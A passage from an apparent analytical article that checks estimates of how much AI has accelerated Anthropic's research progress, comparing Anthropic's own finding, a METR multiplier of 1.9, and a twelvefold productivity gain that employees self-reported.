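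The two estimates of Anthropic's overall acceleration allow a rough check. Anthropic found, also in September, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress, which implies a multiplier below 2 and so an r · s below 0.5. METR's later figure of 1.9, treated as a multiplier, gives an r · s of 0.47, with a range of 0.33 to 0.64. Both results are loose, because the multiplier describes a long-run rate and a year of faster progress may include a one-off jump.

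The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic employees recently reported to METR is less reassuring. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gain would have put the loop at the threshold, because 15% a point compounds to roughly tenfold over 16 points. But the model the employees used presumably scores well above Opus 4.8, which spreads their gain over more points. Self-reported gains also tend to be too high, and faster staff don't make experiments run faster. Even so, the two METR researchers who worked on the September paper write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".
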